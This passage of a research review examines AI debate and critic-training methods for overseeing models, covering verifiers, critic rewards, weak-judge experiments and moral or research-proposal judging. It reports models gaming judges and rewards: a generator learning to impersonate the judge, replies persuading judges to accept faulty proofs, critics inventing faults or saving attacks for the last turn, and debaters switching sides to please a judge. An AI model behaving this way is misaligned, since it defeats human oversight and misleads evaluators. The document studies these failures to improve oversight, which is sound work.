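A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score therefore earned the full reward even if every problem it listed was imaginary. The reward depended on the correct score, so it didn't favour rejection in general, but it also didn't encourage accurate descriptions of the faults.

Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score supported by invented faults earned little. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so the verifier could have improved partly by learning to suit the meta-verifier rather than by finding faults more accurately.

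The researchers then used the verifier to train a proof generator. The generator wrote a proof and an assessment of that proof. If both followed the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score depended on whether the generator predicted the proof's score correctly and whether the problems it reported were real. The generator received nothing for calling a worthless proof perfect, 0.24 for accurately reporting its faults, and 1 for repairing them and recognising that the repaired proof was correct. It lost 0.24 if it invented a fatal fault in a correct proof.

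Fault-finding alone earned about a quarter of the maximum, and the rest came from a better proof. In debate, by contrast, a critic can earn the maximum without proving anything. The generator's proofs also improved substantially when it had several chances to revise them in response to its own assessments. The full system, which generated and revised many proofs in parallel, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

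Adversarial training can also include a check on whether the faults are real. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name one claim in a generator's text that was probably wrong, and an external checker tested that claim. The critic earned 1 if the claim failed the test and 0 if it passed, and the generator earned the reverse. Training both models improved factual accuracy in written text and correctness in code. The critic earns nothing for an invented fault, but it is still not rewarded for supplying the correct fact.

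### Rewarding statements that people accept

Some models do learn to combine opposing views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a model trained to mediate discussions about political questions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. Participants wrote their opinions on a topic such as immigration or universal childcare. The model drafted several group statements, which the participants ranked and criticised. The model then revised the statements, and the participants chose a winner.

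Criticism in this system has a constructive use, because the next draft has to take account of it. The study's 5,734 participants rated the model's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% preferred the model's statements, which included dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority.

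Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to maximise the group's approval. One model wrote statements and another predicted how strongly each person would endorse them. This reward favours statements that people with different views will accept. It favours true statements only if truth makes people more likely to accept them, and vague ones could also do well. According to a system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the system doesn't inform participants, and looks only for common ground among people who are already informed.

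A 2026 follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. It also suggests a different kind of output, a statement of where the group agrees and where it still disagrees, which would preserve a conflict that a consensus statement might hide. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that the philosopher Volpe objects to consensus as the goal on Habermas's own terms, since Habermas didn't argue that deliberation should aim at it.

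Later work has mostly changed who takes part, with less attention to what counts as a good synthesis. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because human participants have limited time to read and respond to drafts.

### Has anyone measured synthesis in debaters?

The closest measurement comes from *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), which had a model answer a question (the thesis), argue against its own answer in a separate context (the antithesis), then decide whether the challenge was right and give a final answer (the synthesis). An answer key determined the rewards, and the model received none for writing the antithesis.

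If the text follows the required format, the reward is the sum of these parts:

- 1 for a correct first answer;
- 0.4 for judging correctly whether the challenger's answer is right;
- 1 for a correct final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the challenger's answer were wrong;
- −0.5 for abandoning a correct first answer and ending up wrong, or for starting wrong, rejecting a correct challenge and staying wrong.

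A model that starts wrong and correctly adopts the challenger's answer earns 1.4. If both earlier answers are wrong and the model finds the right one, it can earn 2.4. The higher reward gives it a direct incentive to construct an answer that neither side had.

Before training, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge 53.3% of the time, and ended up with the right answer 84.1% of the time when only the challenger was right. Training raised the first figure to 88.9% and lowered the second to 53.3%, so the model became much harder to mislead but also harder to correct. It also became somewhat better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Before training, the odds that it kept its answer were six times as high when that answer was right as when the challenger was right. After training, they were nine times as high. Across nine public benchmarks, its accuracy after a challenge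 rose from 50.0% to 55.9%.

This improvement came from rewarding the final answer, not from opposition alone. In a version that rewarded only the first answer, the model went through the same exchange but abandoned correct answers on 14.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 1.0% for the fully trained one. The critic and generator in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment did not give a final answer of this kind.

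Abbasloo and Cheng call their main measure "synthesis accuracy", but it only records whether the final answer is correct. A model can score well by picking the better of two answers without combining anything from them. The label "synthesis" can mislead in training too. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for writing in the form of thesis, antithesis and synthesis, for answering correctly, and for attributing a failure to the right cause. None of these rewards measures whether the synthesis uses both sides.

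Critics can also earn rewards for constructing answers. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that reads several generators' responses and then gives its own. The main part of its learning signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy).

If a quarter of the generators are right, the critic scores 1.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If all of them are right, its highest possible score is 0. The critic therefore gains most by solving problems that the generators couldn't, and it gains nothing by attacking their answers unless its own answer is correct. This scoring requires an answer key, and the critic isn't trying to win a judge's verdict.

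Models can sometimes combine partial solutions when they debate towards a shared answer. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) reports that two teams of AI agents, debating how to express practical problems as mathematical optimisation problems, sometimes reached a correct solution that neither had at the start. The teams' accuracy was between 70.0% and 81.1% on three sets of problems, higher than that of judges who could only choose between the teams' first attempts. But the teams had a common goal, so the result can't show what they would have learned if rewarded for beating each other.

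*Elenchus* (2026) has a person build the position while a language model questions it and points out connections the person may have missed. The person decides which inferences to accept. In AI debate, the person only chooses between positions the models have written.

Researchers could measure synthesis in debaters by giving a model two incomplete solutions, each with a different part of the correct argument, and counting how often it combines the parts into a correct solution. They could run this test before and after the model trains to win debates, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the same problems without an opponent.

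## Which rules of the game change what is rewarded?

In experiments without training, most of debate's benefit came from adding a single critique by an ordinary critic. Making the critic better at winning had no detectable benefit, and further replies had mixed effects. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a generator against fixed critics, which didn't learn, it did no better than a generator with no critic. Whether the critic is trained matters because a fixed critic can't learn to mislead the judge.

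### Searching a tree of possible debates

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to study the generator and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That makes more than 52,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiment, then judged whether the solution was right. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no". From these scores, the group could calculate what would happen if either side kept the best of any number of draws.

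The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate. As an example with invented scores, suppose the model has written one wrong solution and one right one, and two critiques of each.

| | Score without a critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Right solution | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

1. With no critic, the generator draws twice and keeps the solution with the higher score. It ends up with the wrong one three times in four. Compared with a single draw, its win rate rises from 85% to 87.5%, but its accuracy falls from 50% to 25%.
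2. With an ordinary critic, each solution's score is the average over its critiques, which is 0.40 for the wrong solution and 0.70 for the right one. Two draws now favour the right solution, and accuracy is 75%.
3. With an optimised critic, the critic also draws twice and keeps the more damaging critique. The scores fall to 0.30 and 0.675. The right solution still leads, so accuracy stays at 75%, although the generator's win rate drops from 62.5% to about 58%.

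Optimising the critic therefore matters only if it changes which solution scores higher. It can put the wrong solution ahead. If the second critique of the right solution made a false but convincing objection that lowered the score to 0.10, the right solution would still score higher on average, with 0.425 against 0.40 for the wrong one. But it would score lower under the optimised critic, with about 0.26 against 0.30. Optimisation can also help, when a few critiques expose a flaw that most of them miss.

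### What each part added

The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F. The solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from examples, and prove each theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

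Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. A critic countered the exploitation of the judge on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Also optimising the critic barely changed accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy but raised the win rate, which suggests the replies persuaded the judge to accept faulty proofs. The instructions forbade the generator to concede, so it had to defend a proof even if the critique exposed a real error.

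A longer debate also contains more text by the stronger model, which might help regardless of who is arguing. To test this, the group gave the generator extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest critique and reply. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. The broad pattern held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly chosen questions.

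### A counterexample with the wrong answer

These averages hide differences between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques were better at finding an input on which the program failed. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The generator wrote a program using a formula it had checked against only one example.

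Two critiques tested this formula on the same small case, a tree with two arms of length one. The first gave the walk's length as 6 steps, which matches the formula, and the judge remained 59% confident in the program. The second gave it as 4 steps, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample.

The correct value is 5. The first step reaches the tip of one arm. Each two-step trip back through the centre has an even chance of ending at the other tip, so the walk needs four more steps on average to reach it. The second critique was right that the formula fails here, but its own calculation was also wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's score can therefore favour a critique that supports a correct verdict with bad evidence.

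On another programming problem, even the strongest critique failed to find an input that broke the program, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

### How far best-of-N can stand in for training

On the programming problems with replies, an optimised critic looked slightly better than an ordinary one, but the difference could have been chance. The more strongly Arcadia Alignment optimised the critic, the fewer critiques counted towards the result and the noisier the estimates became. The group does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless. Harder questions, or a generator under more pressure to win, might reveal a benefit.

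The ordinary critic was also stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over many critiques had a large effect, while choosing harsher ones had very little effect except on the programming problems with replies. A training run that used one critique per solution would have a noisier reward.

The group argues that best-of-N shows which way training would push a model. Selection changed win rates by more than 20 points and in some cases lowered accuracy, so it was strong enough to reveal judge exploitation. But best-of-N can't show a model carrying a trick from one question to the next, as Kenton and colleagues' generator did when it learned to impersonate the judge. In most of the experiments, the judge also had to answer in one word.

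### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues left the critic free to agree with the solution, and found that it helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Whether it helped depended on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and on whether the judge checked what the critic wrote. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that didn't explain the difference.

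To measure checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. gpt-oss-20B did some verification of its own in 67% of these cases when it read only a solution, but in 16% when it also read a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge verified something in at least 97% of cases after reading a critique. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

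Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* in a June 2026 update, and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution when 60.8% are right scores only 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and generator's defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
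|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
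| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The last two columns are usually close, so the replies added little. In the original three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without replies in 94% to 99% of debates. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that a reply helped on programming problems and puzzles. But it measured the accuracy of the selected solutions, and its critics had to attack every solution, which gave the generator more false objections to answer.

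Some judges did worse after consultancy than with the solution alone, which inflates debate's advantage over consultancy. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. Here debate avoided the harm of an unopposed defence but did not improve on the solution alone. For Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, debate's advantage was about 15 points over consultancy but about 5 points over the solution alone.

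In the update, Elasky and colleagues are also less confident that judges check what they read. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop may be because critics make mistakes on harder questions. Still, they suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. Their earlier review found high rates of checking, but those rates came only from cases where the judge was right.

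A judge that follows the critic does well as long as the critic is usually right. But a critic trained with rewards only for rejected solutions could easily mislead that judge.

### A fixed critic or a trained one

Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic is no better than none.

One possible explanation is that training lets the generator adapt to its critic. In a blog post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find and exploit its flaws. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are such a source. Over many training steps, the generator could learn which errors the fixed critic overlooks, whereas a trained critic could learn to look for them. Choosing among 50 solutions to one question does not let the generator learn this. However, the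 fixed critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs may just have been poor at finding errors.

Wu and colleagues also found trained critics more effective than fixed ones, using an external checker to test each objection. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, training with this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Since a false objection earns nothing, training rewards the critic for knowing where the generator tends to make mistakes. The case for training a critic is strongest when its reward doesn't depend on a judge it can persuade.

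### Changing the critic's reward

Without such a checker, developers can limit the critic's words or use several judges, as Carro and colleagues did. Developers can also change when the critic speaks or how it is rewarded.

The researchers who trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems suggested penalizing spurious critiques, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Someone has to decide which objections are spurious, and if the judge decides, the critic can try to mislead it about that too. The generator would also gain by dismissing sound objections as spurious.

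Kenton and colleagues don't require an honest critic. They compare their ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They think a penalty would be worthwhile only if it led the generator to produce better solutions.

The same Qwen3-30B researchers proposed simultaneous closing statements because their critic had learned to save its attack for the last turn. Elasky and colleagues already had both sides speak simultaneously in each round, but they didn't train the debaters, so their results don't show whether the rule discourages that tactic. The rule would stop the critic from tailoring its closing statement to the generator's, but the critic could still end with a new objection that the generator couldn't answer. Giving the generator the last word addresses this more directly, though it helped only with a weakened judge when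 Kenton and colleagues tried it.

Telling the critic that it may concede isn't enough, because training overrode that instruction in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. In the prover-estimator protocol, the critic assigns probabilities to claims, so it can agree with a true claim by giving it a high probability. For ordinary debate, Elasky and colleagues propose a reward under which one side still gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both receive nothing if they are right and both lose if they are wrong.

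Suppose that each gain or loss is 1, and that the judge will accept a correct solution if the critic agrees with it. If the critic objects instead, it persuades the judge with probability p. Its average reward for objecting is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Under the new reward, agreeing earns 0, so a critic does better by objecting only if the objection works more than half the time. Under Kenton and colleagues' reward, agreeing also earns about 0, but an objection earns p on average, where p is the chance that it works, so a critic gains by objecting even if it rarely succeeds. The new reward would therefore discourage nitpicks that only occasionally work, but it would not restrain a critic that can usually mislead the judge.

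This reward also creates other incentives. Without an answer key, the judge has to decide whether both sides are wrong, so the generator and critic can safely agree on any false solution that the judge accepts. The generator gets no reward when the critic accepts a correct solution but is rewarded when the critic objects and loses, so it might learn to write correct solutions that invite weak objections. Elasky and colleagues want to train models with this reward but have not yet reported doing so. Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler rule that allowed draws, and it worked no better than having no critic.

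Elasky and colleagues also tried having two generators propose rival solutions. They dropped the idea because debaters judged only on their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other's arguments.

### What remains adversarial about a fixed critic

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' update objected that their method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, and that oversight research needs to test adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game isn't adversarial. The critic may agree with the solution and is not rewarded for winning.

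Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic is adversarial in a limited sense. Like the devil's advocate that Stevens and Cohen describe, it is told to attack every solution but gains nothing when an attack succeeds. Only the generator is under pressure to win, which it can do by writing a solution that withstands criticism or one whose errors this critic misses.

The original argument for debate assumes that both sides play as well as they can, so it doesn't cover the second possibility. A developer who keeps the critic fixed may let the generator surpass it, but training the critic to win could teach it to mislead the judge. A third option is to train the critic separately on known errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT, and update it as the generator improves. The critic could then adapt without being rewarded for persuading the judge, but someone would have to keep supplying errors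 as subtle as the generator's own.

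## What happens on questions with no checkable answer?

When a question has no checkable answer, researchers can see which debater won but can't tell whether it should have won. Nearly all the evidence about training therefore comes from questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They could not have seen the fall in accuracy without an answer key.

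Answers can be uncheckable for different reasons. People may never agree on the right answer to a moral dilemma. It can take months of work to find out whether a research proposal is good. Heath points out that philosophers have no experiments to correct their mistakes. Asking a stronger model to check the results is not a safe substitute, because training can teach a model to mislead the stronger one too. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this when they read their models' outputs.

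No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against each other on questions with no checkable answer. The nearest evidence comes from moral debates between models that weren't trained to debate, and from a model that learned to argue about moral dilemmas with itself as the judge.

### Arguing for and against a belief

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a web developer should disable users' privacy settings to make money. The researchers asked four language models each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145. They concede that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

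Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers told it about a judge whose personality conflicted with its belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching, since two models switched more often in debate and the other two more often in consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent.

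Irving and colleagues counted the freedom to choose a side as a safeguard, because no debater has to lie. These results suggest that the safeguard works only if the judge is easiest to persuade of the truth. If a debater expects the judge to prefer a particular answer, it may choose that answer instead of the true one.

The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality and was instructed to be objective. All four models persuaded it more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

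But the judge's own opinions could also explain the result. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and favoured the same position 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Many of the questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, so the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. A debater arguing for its own belief would then often be arguing for what the judge already believed. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

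Speaking order mattered too. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than the 145 or so expected if order made no difference. People judging the detective debates had favoured the first speaker, so the direction of the bias may depend on the judge or the format.

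### Better ratings for the less persuasive argument

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments without seeing the debates they came from. Each comparison paired two arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for its belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also rated these arguments as slightly more attacking.

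The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they question how far that comparison holds. Ratings from a single model also can't show whether the evidence in the arguments was good.

These findings cast doubt on replacing the judge's verdict with quality ratings as a reward. Rewarding verdicts would favour positions the judge already holds, while rewarding quality would tend to favour arguments for positions the model rejects. Such arguments may still be sound, since the model's belief could be wrong, and a good devil's advocate should be able to write them. But a high rating for clarity or evidence isn't enough to decide which position to accept. A debater trained on these ratings could become better at making any position look well supported.

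### A model that judged its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested what happens when training does reward the quality of moral arguments. They hoped a model that learned to argue well would also learn to judge well. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked a formal version of each dilemma to confirm that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

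For each dilemma, the model argued from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which took 56 judgments. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. From these results, the researchers estimated a strength s for each answer, using the formula

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + νe^(sⱼ)),

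where ν is greater than 1 and allows for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. The reward was an answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other seven. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the others.

This was a competition, but not a debate. The answers didn't reply to one another, and no critic looked for errors.

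The judge had seemed good enough for the task. On about two-thirds of 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it reached the same verdict whichever argument came first. On those pairs, it chose the argument people had rated higher 78.5% of the time.

After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured words like "must" more strongly than any other feature the researchers tracked. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with others written at the same time, so it couldn't stop all of them from getting longer together.

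The researchers call the trained model "decisive but pliable". They measured this on ambiguous moral choices, online requests for advice, and fables with a known moral.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the way the user has framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
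| Sides with the narrator, whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show that the model became more decisive. The researchers call it pliable because, as the next two rows show, it accepted users' framing more often and was still about as likely to side with whoever was speaking. Its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 percentage points, a small loss but larger than chance variation between fables would explain.

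The figures for indirect advice and framing are less certain because the model scored its own answers. Scoring by a larger Gemma model confirmed the direction of both changes, but it showed the untrained model accepting the user's framing in 54.3% of replies, ten times the small model's figure. Each version was trained only once. Two other versions, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgement.

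De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the user's premise is the easiest starting point. In a debate, both sides receive the same question. If both can argue from its premise, neither gains much by challenging it, even though a challenge might help. Their experiment can't show how debaters would behave, or whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same style.

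### Can models judge research proposals?

Experts can provide a comparison for research proposals even when nobody knows which would succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' initial preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance, with those of others who had scored the same proposals. When researchers were highly confident in their revised preferences, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher was confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with the label on these pairs 77%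 of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none did clearly better than guessing. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals. With only 92 pairs, a score between about 40% and 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing, so a model that scored below 50% doesn't necessarily prefer worse proposals.

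The comparison also somewhat favours the experts, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the experts or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues generated each proposal in response to a question, and the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question even though the researchers had told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. If one of these models judged a debate about research proposals, a debater might win by stressing how directly its proposal answers the question,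 whether or not the research is worth doing.

### What could replace an answer key?

The most direct substitute for a checkable answer is expert agreement, which *TASTE* uses. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related substitute, peer reviewers' soundness scores, to label 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

Expert agreement is weakest as a guide on the hardest questions. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of their researchers' disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. Discussion may not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Dropping the disputed pairs produces cleaner labels, but it also removes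 many of the questions on which a reliable judge would be most useful. Experts who agree may also share a mistake, and a debater trained to match their verdicts would learn to repeat it.

Checking for consistency is cheaper and needs no experts. If a judge changes its verdict when two speeches swap places, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, unless the two positions are equally good. A developer could use this to detect a bias towards the second speaker without knowing the right answer. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer would pass the check.

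Consistency is also easy to produce without better judgement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed the untrained Gemma model four selected examples of the answers they wanted. It then changed its verdict with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, less often than the trained model did, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. The choice of test therefore matters, and the trained model improved when the test swapped the options but hardly at all when it told the same story from the other person's side. A developer has to know in advance which changes shouldn't affect the answer, and on a disputed moral question people may disagree about that too.

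Some answers become checkable later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave language models research literature that ended in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. A judge easily swayed by presentation would therefore miss much of the difference.

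What a field publishes is still an imperfect measure of which ideas were good, because researchers also follow fashions and funding, and a good idea may go unused. In *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst reviews, which suggests that most of them weren't good ideas that researchers had overlooked. But that check again relied on expert opinion. *TastyBench* instead uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, but describes this as probably a flawed measure of good research.

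Waiting for outcomes also slows training, which needs verdicts on thousands of arguments. A developer could use old questions whose outcomes are now known, provided the model hasn't already learned those outcomes. Many moral and philosophical questions may never have an outcome to check against.
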